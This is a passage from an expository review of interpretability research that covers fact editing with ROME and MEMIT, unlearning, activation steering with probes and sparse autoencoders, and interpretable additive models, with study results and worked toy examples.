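We can apply the same formula to the loan network. Its output weights are 2 and −3, and Ben's key is his pair of activations, (1, 3), which gives his score of −7. Suppose the lender wants to raise his score to 0.5. Without $C$, the formula changes the weights to 2.75 and −0.75. Ana's key is (3, 0), so the edit unintentionally raises her score from 6 to 8.25. Now suppose that $h_1$ is typically three times as large as $h_2$ among other applicants, which we can represent by giving $C$ the diagonal entries 9 and 1. The weights become about 2.09 and −0.53. Ben still scores 0.5, but Ana's score rises by only 0.27, because $C$ reduces the change to the weight on $h_1$, the unit that is typically more active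 for other applicants. The score of an applicant whose key resembles Ben's will still change a lot.

ROME did well on the tests available at the time. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts to write into models. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and on 96.4% of paraphrases. On similar subjects, it still gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning also reached 100% on the edited sentence, but its score on similar subjects fell to 40.4%. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but it still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

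On average, edits worked best at roughly the tokens and layers where tracing effects were largest. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts. They presented ROME as a research tool because it edits only one fact at a time, in one direction. For example, "The Space Needle is a landmark in Seattle" and "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

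### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

Averages can agree even if tracing says nothing useful about any particular fact. Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing and editing fact by fact. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already knew and traced each through the MLPs of its 28 layers, restoring five adjacent layers at a time. Many of the facts peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit. They then used ROME to rewrite each fact at nine different layers, and scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

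$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(o_{\text{new}}) - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{new}})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{new}})}$$

If it helps to edit a fact where the model stores it, edits at a layer should succeed more often for facts with a strong tracing effect there. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

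That last comparison partly reflects how easily ROME changes an answer. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation between facts for tracing to explain. Scores on paraphrases varied more. The layer alone explained 27.9% of that variance, and adding the tracing results raised this to 30.3%. Tracing helps somewhat more here, but still very little in choosing where to edit.

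Hase and colleagues also tested whether tracing helps with other kinds of edit. They tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, and changing the answer to the one the model gave when noise was added to the subject. They also used MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. In "Fact Forcing", the variant closest to causal tracing, they trained the model to give the right answer despite the noise. Only in this variant did edits clearly work better where tracing effects were strong. With fine-tuning across five layers, the choice of layer explained 63.4% of the variance in edit success, and adding tracing effects raised this to 66.6%. Even then, always choosing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using tracing to choose.

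The result hardly changed for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, which suggests that it doesn't arise just because facts are spread across so many layers that every edit hits part of them. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from other layers, since each layer adds to a running total that later layers take as input. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If so, tracing can correctly show where a model keeps a fact without showing the best place to change it.

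Tracing was still somewhat useful because it drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens. It provided a general rule about which part of the model to change, but not how to treat one fact differently from another.

### Successful edits at random places

Researchers often use editing as evidence for localization. They propose that part of a network is responsible for a behaviour, edit that part, and count a change in the behaviour as confirmation. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tests how strongly such a change supports the proposed location.

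Wang and Veitch studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, the units that copy information between tokens. Earlier work had used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from activations, to identify 16 of these heads as carrying truthfulness. Adding vectors to those heads made the model answer more truthfully on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Wang and Veitch repeated this and found that the same procedure worked much worse on 16 random heads. By the usual standard, this would be convincing evidence that the chosen heads have a special role in truthfulness.

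But the procedure used the same activations to choose the heads and to construct the vectors, so heads that were hard to probe also got poor vectors. Wang and Veitch instead used pairs of truthful and untruthful answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Editing the 16 chosen heads this way worked about as well as fine-tuning across every layer, but editing 16 random heads often worked just as well. They then edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five of these single-head edits matched that fine-tuning, though none of the five heads had a high probe score.

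The same thing can happen in the loan network. Changing the output weight on $h_2$ from −3 to −1 raises the cutoff to 75%, but so does changing the weight on $h_1$ from 2 to 6. The second change gives every applicant three times the score that the first change does, so the decisions are identical.

Wang and Veitch studied one behaviour in one fairly old model, and their trained edits are more powerful than the simple vectors they replaced. Location also mattered to some extent, because edits to 19 of the 24 single heads did not match fine-tuning. But anyone who cites a successful edit as evidence that they have localized a behaviour also needs to show that equally well-trained edits fail elsewhere.

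### Localizing a mechanism

One reply to Hase and colleagues is that causal tracing is a poor way to localize facts for editing. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) distinguish methods that select any part with a large effect on the output from methods that first identify what each part does. Recalling that an athlete plays basketball involves two stages. Some MLPs look up the sport and add it to the activations for the athlete's name, then later parts extract it and turn it into an answer. Guo and colleagues argue that output-based methods such as causal tracing tend to pick the extraction stage. An edit there may block one way of expressing the fact without removing the fact.

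They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using facts about 1,567 athletes and facts from CounterFact. For the athletes, they trained probes to read the sport from each layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. For CounterFact, they first found the components that write the answer, and then the MLPs that feed into them. They fine-tuned only the chosen components and compared the results with fine-tuning components chosen by causal tracing, components chosen at random, and the whole model.

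Guo and colleagues agreed with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing. Editing the parts of the model it identified often worked no better than training the whole model. Editing the lookup layers worked better when the questions changed form. After edits that gave chosen athletes a different sport, models edited at those layers picked the new sport on multiple-choice questions far more often than models edited in any other way. Guo and colleagues then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes. Models edited by causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts about the other half, while models edited at the lookup layers recovered about 20%.

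This is good evidence that knowing what a part does can make an edit more durable, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. Guo and colleagues chose one set of layers for all the athletes, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing could identify the best layer to edit for each fact. The relearning test was informative only for edits to chosen athletes, because on the other tasks the models relearned the facts too easily or not at all, whichever parts had been edited. When Guo and colleagues changed the sport of all the athletes in one sport to golf, most ways of choosing which parts to edit worked about equally well.

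The test matters most for unlearning, which means removing information, such as a private phone number, from a trained model. An edit that changes the model's answer is not enough if someone can later recover the old one. Researchers can't test whether an unlearning method changes the right weights in an ordinary model, because they don't know which weights hold the information.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by deciding in advance where the information would be stored. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on a mixture of ordinary text and personal details, such as phone numbers and driver's licences, for 1,200 invented people. They split the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights, drawn from a pool containing most of the model's weights. Text about a group could update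 only that group's weights. They then used unlearning methods to try to remove the information about three groups while keeping the information about the other three.

Current unlearning methods did well when judged by the models' outputs, but they showed little tendency to change the weights that stored the information, and attacks could recover it. When Boglioni and colleagues supplied the correct location, even a simple method removed the information thoroughly and resisted those attacks. Correct localization can therefore be very useful when there is a definite location to find. LACUNA's models had a definite location because the researchers put the information there, but ordinary training may mix information much more. Boglioni and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues, which found that success at unlearning did not depend on targeting the weights that localization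 methods had picked out.

How much a model mixes its information seems to affect how much unlearning damages its other knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning methods fixed and varied only the model. With all three methods tried, models that kept the unwanted knowledge more separate from the rest lost less of what they were meant to keep. Localization can also go out of date, because training an edit changes the network that researchers mapped. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) compared ways of choosing parts before an update. It found that methods based on gradients, which are computed during training and measure the effects of tiny weight changes, were better at identifying the parts that would matter afterwards.

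### Realistic tests and repeated edits

The high scores from 2022 came from tests that were easier than ordinary use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct models' wrong answers, then graded the models' full replies. The average success rate on Llama 2 was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier studies. Two methods that store edits in added modules lowered the average, scoring 1.2% and 21.6%. ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%, slightly below a form of fine-tuning at 61.1%.

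Much of the gap came from a testing practice called teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies each correct token before the model predicts the next. Suppose the new answer to a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". A model that would have started with the wrong name can still score on "Conrad" and "Röntgen". Earlier tests also cut replies off at the length of the right answer, which hid errors later in the reply. For example, one reply to a question about when April Fools' Day ends at noon was "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". In one comparison on Llama-3-8B, ROME's score fell from 95.4% to 47.8% when Yang and colleagues let the model finish its reply.

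Repeated edits did more damage. After 1,000 corrections made one at a time, average success across all methods and models was 9.3%, and ROME and MEMIT were at or near zero. Fine-tuning kept 40.5% of its corrections, but the fine-tuned models answered few unrelated questions correctly. MEMIT did better when it made all the edits in one batch, but no method Yang and colleagues tested in batches reached 30% success on 1,000 edits.

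Newer techniques have reduced this problem, at least on simple tests. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 with nine methods, all of which choose a layer and token before editing. They used a technique from AlphaEdit to protect earlier edits during later ones. After the CounterFact edits with MEMIT, Llama-3-8B still gave the exact new answer for 98.2% of them.

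Liu and colleagues then tested edited models on negated prompts. They edited models to say that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother language was English instead of French, and asked the models to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The models often answered "English" again. With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, this happened for 69.4% of CounterFact edits. Editing a model to say that her language is not English had much the same effect as editing it to say that it is, and the model usually completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English" too.

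We should expect this from how these methods work. A model of this kind processes text from left to right, so its activations at "Darrieux" are the same whether "is" or "is not" comes next. An edit keyed to that token supplies "English" in both cases, and any adjustment for "not" has to happen in later layers. Unedited language models can also handle negation badly, so a fairer comparison would include facts they learned in training. On one of the four collections of facts, MEMIT produced the new answer to negated questions only 6.2% of the time, so the failure is less universal than Liu and colleagues suggest.

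In their other test, which is harder to explain away, they asked edited models whether the new fact was true or false. After being edited with MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B produced the new answer directly for 93.4% of CounterFact edits, but judged the new fact true only 37.3% of the time.

### Writing a fact where the model will read it

Edits are even less reliable when a question depends on the new fact but doesn't ask for it directly. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that methods that change weights scored below 50% on RippleEdits, a set of about 5,000 edits with questions about related facts. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. Later methods have improved on this. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a score 9.4% higher than its strongest rival on questions that chain two to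 four facts. But its method is also given the other changed facts in each chain, and the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one to count as a success.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) explains the failure in more detail and uses that explanation to make better edits. Suppose a model is edited to make a woman a citizen of Japan. When asked for her citizenship, the model gives Japan as her country, but when asked for her country's head of state, it often names the leader of her old country. Shi collected 213 such questions, in which the answer is never the word that the edit taught. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B answered 30% of them correctly without writing out the steps, compared with 54% for the original facts.

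To find the cause, Shi took the phrase "the country of citizenship of" followed by a person's name, and replaced the activations at its end with the model's own activations for the country. This helped the model answer the rest of the question when done in early-to-middle layers but not in late ones, so the model starts using the country well before it produces an answer. In fine-tuned models, the activations for the phrase still resembled those for the old country more than the new one in most questions, so fine-tuning had taught the model to say "Japan" without changing the activations that later steps use.

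Shi then added a training term that makes the activations for the phrase match the model's activations for "Japan" in a neutral sentence. Accuracy on the 213 questions rose to 71%. On Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B it reached 62% and 63%, again higher than those models' accuracy with their original facts. On related questions from RippleEdits, the method scored between 49% and 63%, roughly double the score of a rival method that trains on worked examples of chained reasoning.

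Here an explanation clearly led to a better edit. The location helped. On Qwen2.5-7B, matching the activations where the model starts reading the country gave 57% to 59% accuracy, compared with 71% where it finishes. But knowing what to write there mattered more. When Shi used the same layer but pushed the activations toward the output that makes the model say the new answer, accuracy fell to between 22% and 23% across the three models.

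AlphaEdit, which edits early MLPs without checking where later steps read the edits, reached 46% to 53% on the same questions. It failed almost completely when the edited fact came second in the chain, because the question then doesn't name the subject the edit is tied to. But it preserved other facts much better, keeping 93% to 99% of those tested. On Qwen2.5-7B, Shi's method kept 92% of unrelated facts but only 66% of facts of the same kind about other people and things. On Llama-3-8B, it kept only 46% of these same-kind facts. Using it to change one woman's citizenship could therefore leave the model wrong about many other people's citizenship.

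## Does a signal that reveals a behaviour also control it?

Shi's edits worked because they changed the activations that later layers use. Steering changes activations directly, so researchers have to know which ones to change. To find them, they usually look for a signal that reveals the behaviour. If a pattern in the activations shows that a model is about to invent an answer, changing that pattern seems an obvious way to prevent the invention.

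### Finding a direction and adding it

Let $h$ be the list of activations for one token at one layer. In Gemma 2-2B, a small open Google model used in many of these experiments, the list has 2,304 numbers. A direction is another list $w$ of the same length. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products gives $w \cdot h$, a score for how strongly the activations point in that direction. Researchers commonly find $w$ with a probe, a difference of means or a sparse autoencoder.

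To train a probe, they collect activations from texts that contain a concept and texts that don't. They then adjust $w$ and a constant $b$ until the following estimate of the probability that the concept is present fits the labels as well as possible:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

A difference of means takes no training. Researchers average the activations over each group of texts and subtract one average from the other:

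$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled texts. It is a second network that breaks activations into many features, of which only a few are active at once, and then rebuilds the activations from them:

$$z_i = f(e_i \cdot h + b_i) \qquad \hat{h} = c + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the activity of feature $i$, $f$ sets low values to zero, and training brings $\hat{h}$ close to $h$. Each feature has one direction for detecting it, $e_i$, and another for adding it back, $d_i$. Another language model usually writes the feature's label from texts on which the feature is most active.

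Steering adds a multiple of the chosen direction to the activations, and later layers carry on from the result:

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

A positive strength $\alpha$ is meant to promote the concept and a negative one to suppress it. But none of the formulas for finding $w$ involves the model's output, so a direction can separate two kinds of text perfectly and still have little effect on what the model writes.

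Imagine a model with only two activations per question. They average (2, 1) for questions about real places and (8, 1) for questions about invented ones, with little variation. The difference of means is (6, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to length 1, and a cutoff at $h_1 = 5$ separates the two kinds of question perfectly. Suppose that later layers compute a refusal score

$$r = h_1 + 8h_2$$

and that the model declines to answer if $r$ reaches 40. A typical question about an invented place scores only 16, so the model makes up an answer. The direction that raises $r$ fastest is (1, 8), or about (0.12, 0.99) at length 1. We can compare it with the detection direction by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones:

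$$\cos = \frac{(1,0) \cdot (1,8)}{1 \times \sqrt{65}} \approx 0.12$$

That is an angle of about 83 degrees. Raising $r$ from 16 to 40 takes a strength of 3 along the second direction but 24 along the first. Steering that strongly along the first direction pushes $h_1$ to 32, four times its usual value for invented places. In real models, changes that large tend to turn the text into gibberish. If the refusal score were $-h_1 + 8h_2$, the detector would be just as accurate, but steering towards "invented" would make the model refuse less.

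Noise can also make a probe's direction a poor choice for steering. If one activation carries a concept plus some noise, and another carries only the noise, the best probe subtracts the second from the first. Steering along the probe's direction then changes an activation that has nothing to do with the concept. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) cites this problem as a reason to steer with a sparse autoencoder's $d_i$ instead of its $e_i$. The model may also hold the same concept in several forms, such as one vector for toxicity and a transformed copy of it at other tokens. A probe may detect one form while the output depends on the other. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) calls this mismatch a "predict/control discrepancy".

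### Code fences and invented countries

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, looked for this mismatch in two behaviours of Gemma 2-2B. The first was wrapping JSON, a format that programs read, in code fences, the marks that set off code in a chat reply. The model did this every time it was asked for an answer in JSON. Each token has a row in the model's final weights that raises its probability. The team subtracted the row for the fence from the row for the brace that opens unfenced JSON. The resulting direction separated fenced replies from unfenced ones. Adding it in layers 20 to 25 had no effect at strengths below 2.5, but above 3.5 it removed every fence while keeping the JSON valid and the answers correct. None of 100 random directions did so.

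This adjustment is clean, but the team started from a direction built to change the output rather than from a detector. They then found that this direction could also detect the behaviour. A detector they built from average activations was nearly perpendicular to it.

The second behaviour was making up facts. The team asked 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real things. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two sets with an AUC of 1.000. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Another detector in the same model separated obscure real things from famous ones almost as well, which suggests the probe may not have relied only on the odd look of the invented names. The model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented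 things.

The difference of means also separated the questions perfectly, but steering along it made the model refuse less and fabricate more. A sparse autoencoder feature was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, yet amplifying it up to 50 times didn't increase refusals. Galeone and colleagues suggest that a mechanism for copying names dominates the output. After the Norlandia question, the model gave the fragment "Nor" a probability of about 99% as the next token, and removing the detection signal hardly changed that probability.

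Galeone and colleagues also compared two directions they built by hand from words that often open a reply. The detection direction adds the rows for cautious openers (I, Unfortunately, There, It, This) and subtracts those for confident ones (The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1). The refusal direction adds the rows for No, cannot, doesn't and I, and subtracts those for The, Yes, is and It. The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, and it stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models from three families. They treat this small, consistent value as a sign of the gap between detection and control.

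The word lists offer a simpler explanation, because they overlap. Both directions add "I" and subtract "The", and they treat "It" in opposite ways. If the rows for different tokens were perpendicular and equally long, the overlap alone would give

$$\cos = \frac{\tfrac{1}{5} \cdot \tfrac{1}{4}\,(1 + 1 - 1)}{\sqrt{10/25}\,\sqrt{8/16}} \approx 0.11$$

Real rows are less tidy, but much of the consistent value may come from using the same words in every model. The failed steering attempts are much better evidence for the gap than the cosine is.

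### Does the angle predict what will work?

If the detection and refusal directions are far apart, a direction between them might combine the strengths of both. Galeone and colleagues rotated the hand-made detection direction towards the refusal direction by an angle $\theta$:

$$d(\theta) = \cos\theta \; d_{\text{detect}} + \sin\theta \; d_{\perp}$$

where $d_{\perp}$ is the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the detection direction. They chose 15 degrees and tested it on new questions. For 30 obviously invented names, such as "Karvistan", refusals rose from 40% to 73%. For 30 plausible inventions, such as the "Treaty of Valmora", they rose from 13% to 60%. The model wrongly refused one of 55 questions about real things.

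These are useful gains, but the rotation may have little to do with them. The team compared the rotated direction with no steering, and did not test the unrotated one on the new questions. In an earlier trial with 20 invented things, the model refused 12 without steering, 17 with the unrotated direction and 18 with the rotated one. The hand-made detection direction already promotes words such as "Unfortunately", so we would expect it to produce some refusals without rotation.

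Galeone and colleagues report that the cosine between the detector and the control direction doesn't show in advance which behaviours can be steered, though they had hoped it would. When they built the detector from activations and the control direction from output words, the cosine was close to chance for both code fences and fabrication. The two differed in how well the control direction could also detect the behaviour, with an AUC close to 1 for code fences and about 0.7 for fabrication. The larger Gemma 2-9B had nearly the same cosine as Gemma 2-2B but resisted the same steering.

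Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, reached a different result with models of 7 billion and 32 billion weights, the second being the largest model in any of these comparisons. Gangloff built difference-of-means vectors for emotions and mathematical concepts, and compared each with the direction that most raises the probability of the concept's name. In the 32-billion model, the cosine between the two averaged 0.09 for emotions and was typically about 0.01 for mathematical concepts. Gangloff then ranked all tokens by how much steering raised their probability. Emotion names typically ranked between 20th and 40th, and technical terms such as "monoid" typically ranked between 16,000th and 29,000th. Across 48 mathematical concepts, names ranked closer to the top when the cosine was higher, with a correlation of −0.85 between the cosine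 and the logarithm of the rank.

We can expect this from the two-activation example, where the effect of steering equals its strength times the cosine. With a cosine of 0.01, the concept vector would need 100 times the strength of the best direction for the same effect, and the text becomes incoherent long before that. A cosine of 0.09, or an angle of about 85 degrees, requires only 11 times the strength, so directions that look almost perpendicular can still steer the model when there are thousands of dimensions.

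The two results probably differ because Gangloff calculated the control direction from how a small change at the chosen layer would affect the final output. Galeone and colleagues took theirs from lists of words and looked at whole refusals, which depend on much more than the next token. A cosine seems informative when one of the two directions is already known to have the desired effect, but someone who knows that direction can steer with it and doesn't need the detector.

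Gangloff suggests that emotions are easier to steer than mathematical concepts because they affect nearly every word of a text, whereas the next word in a mathematical text is often a connecting word that has little to do with the concept. A lack of knowledge doesn't explain the difficulty, since a probe on the 32-billion-parameter model could tell true statements such as "the integers are an abelian group" from false ones with an AUC of 0.98.

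### Detection and steering compared

Galeone and colleagues examined only two behaviours. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts in each of two layers of both Gemma 2-2B and Gemma 2-9B. The detection test measured how well each method distinguished texts containing the concept from texts without it, some of which used a related word in another sense. For steering, a language model gave each reply three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these grades, so a reply graded zero on any of them scores zero overall.

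| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Direction trained to detect and steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
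| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Probes detected concepts about as well as any method but were among the worst at steering. Even within the same set of sparse autoencoder features, choosing the feature that best detects each concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

ReFT-r1 shows that one direction can both detect a concept and steer a model towards it reasonably well, if it is trained to do both. Prompting the model to include the concept still worked better, and the gap grew with model size. Jørgensen and Hansen think this comparison is a little unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That helps explain why prompting works better, but it doesn't make steering more effective for a developer who wants to change a model. Steering may still be worthwhile if users can get the model to ignore its instructions.

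Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, found much the same with simpler topics. They trained probes to recognise ten topics, including coffee, chess and yoga, in four models with up to 8 billion weights. Every probe classified all its test sentences correctly. They then tried to make the models mention each topic in reply to open-ended prompts, and measured the relative size of the change:

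$$\frac{\lVert h' - h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Probes, differences of means and sparse autoencoders all needed much larger changes than the logit lens, which reads activations through the model's own output weights. With the logit lens, about half of the replies mentioned the topic, without much loss of coherence. But its features are single tokens, so it couldn't make a model write in French. Steered replies could be odd even at the best strength, such as one from Gemma 2-2B that began, "The coolest wildlife I've ever spotted was a yoga class in a tree." Prompting again did better than any method that changes activations.

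Directions from sparse autoencoders were nearly perpendicular to those from the logit lens, even when both got the model to mention the topic. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder directions mostly reflect words the model has already processed, while the logit lens directions mostly reflect words it is about to output. Joshi and colleagues warned of this case, in which very different vectors steer equally well.

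### A coffee feature that responds to coffins

People who use a sparse autoencoder usually see a feature's label rather than its direction, and the label can be wrong. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested features from published sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights). Some worked as their labels suggested. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. The unsteered model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, and amplifying the feature changed this to coffee.

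Another feature, labelled "references to coffee", turned out to respond to the token "coff". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote about a casket instead of a coffin. The feature detected and controlled the same token, but its label was wrong. A developer who trusted the label and suppressed the feature to stop a chatbot from discussing coffee would have changed what it wrote about funerals.

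Ronge and colleagues found several more labels that would mislead a developer. A feature for "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also responded to exposure in photography, and suppressing it removed the word "exposure" in that context too. A feature for drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", was active on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" alone. Five features in one layer had labels about different aspects of coffee, but the team couldn't tell them apart using words chosen to match each label. Slightly amplifying the only tennis feature in another layer changed the model's answer about its favourite sport from baseball to soccer.

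These examples show that someone has to test a feature's effects before relying on its label. The examples were hand-picked, so we can't use them to estimate how common such failures are.

### Choosing features by their effects

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that sparse autoencoders did badly in AxBench because researchers chose features by what activates them. They propose two scores for each feature. Both use a list of the 20 tokens that the feature's direction $d_i$ most promotes when read through the model's output weights. The input score is the share of the tokens that most activate the feature that also appear on this list. For the output score, researchers give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and compute

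$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

where $p$ and $r$ are the probability and rank of whichever listed token ranks highest, and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. A high score means that amplifying the feature makes the model much more likely to produce one of the listed words.

Features in Gemma 2 rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. One feature responded strongly to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Amplifying the feature made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. Another feature, whose direction promotes "hair", had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Features with high input scores were mostly in early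 layers, and those with high output scores were mostly in late layers.

Arad and colleagues then reran the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2-9B, using only features with high output scores. They report scores two to three times as high as before, close to those of methods that need labelled examples. Part of this gain did not come from the filter, because their own unfiltered run already scored 0.293 in layer 20 and 0.387 in layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the original test. Relative to that unfiltered run, the strictest filter raised the scores by 86% and 21%. Each concept had only one feature, so the filter also dropped any concept whose feature failed the filter, while the other methods' averages covered every concept. The output score predicts well which features will steer, but it doesn't supply a working feature for every concept.

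Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest that poor labels were also to blame. They matched features in Gemma 2-9B to the tags that users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, give their posts. If a feature was active mainly on posts tagged "baseball", they labelled it "baseball". On several of the sites, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. Leaving out their filter, which was based on Arad and colleagues' output score, made little difference. So features that match a human label well often steer the model towards that topic, at least for well-known topics and the 50 best matches on each site. Jørgensen and Hansen still describe steering as "controlled damage" and think it is more useful in research than in products.

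*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, for several tasks and steering methods, picking the features that correlate best with a behaviour isn't the best way to steer. It also finds that features pointing in nearly the same direction as a probe can steer about as well as the top-ranked ones. This would make sense if sparse autoencoders often split one concept among several features.

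### Detectors that do steer

With better data, the same direction can often be used both to detect a behaviour and to steer it. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) used language models to write roughly two million short stories in matched pairs. The stories in each pair shared a setting but differed in one respect, such as whether a character was honest or deceptive. The researchers then computed difference-of-means vectors for 1,036 contrasts in six models with 8 to 9 billion weights. Using these vectors, they found real examples of every contrast in chat logs or web text. They also steered the models' replies, with average scores between 1.18 and 1.27 on a scale adapted from AxBench. For example, they asked Qwen3-8B to argue that it was better than its rivals. Steering it along one vector towards overclaiming made it call itself "the ultimate genius",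 while steering it the other way made it offer to discuss its limitations.

Those scores are far above the 0.239 that differences of means scored in AxBench, but the tests were different. AxBench asked models to work a concept into replies to unrelated instructions, whereas Scherbakov and colleagues wrote neutral prompts on each contrast's theme and reported results for the best combination of layer and strength. Their success suggests that steering works much better when the prompt is already related to the concept. This fits Gangloff's finding that mathematical vectors changed only texts where the concept was already relevant.

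They also measured how much data a good direction needs. With eight stories on each side, the vectors already separated new stories well, with a typical AUC between 0.81 and 0.93, but two vectors built from different stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories on each side, the AUC rose to at least 0.985 and the cosine similarity to more than 0.9. A detector can become accurate while its direction still depends heavily on which stories were used, so high accuracy alone is a poor reason to steer with it.

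Steering can also have predictable effects outside language models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on a model that plans a car's path from a single camera. Groups of features matched left turns, right turns and driving straight, and some individual features responded when the team edited the image to change a traffic light or to add or remove a stop sign. Turning single features up or down shifted the planned path sideways, bent it or changed the braking, and the effect grew steadily with the size of the adjustment. The planner computes its candidate paths directly from the activations that the team steered, which may be why the effects were regular. The tests used recorded scenes, so they don't show how a steered car would behave once its own movements changed the camera's view.

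## Models and training methods in which an explanation is also a means of change

Steering often fails because researchers have to find a direction in a network that nobody designed for steering. Some models make this search unnecessary, because the numbers that people read are the ones the model adds up to reach its answer. The simplest are additive models, whose prediction is a sum of one function per input:

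$$s = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

Training sets the constant $b$ and the shape of each function. Anyone can plot $f_1$ and see how much a patient's age, for instance, adds to the prediction. They can also redraw the graph without changing the other terms.

### A model that found asthma protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a less accurate method that produced readable rules learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment lowered their risk of death below that of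 other patients. A hospital that relied on the rule would have sent home people who needed that care.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as removing the asthma input or retraining without asthmatic patients. But nobody could tell what else needed fixing, so they rejected the networks and chose logistic regression, a simpler model with one weight per input.

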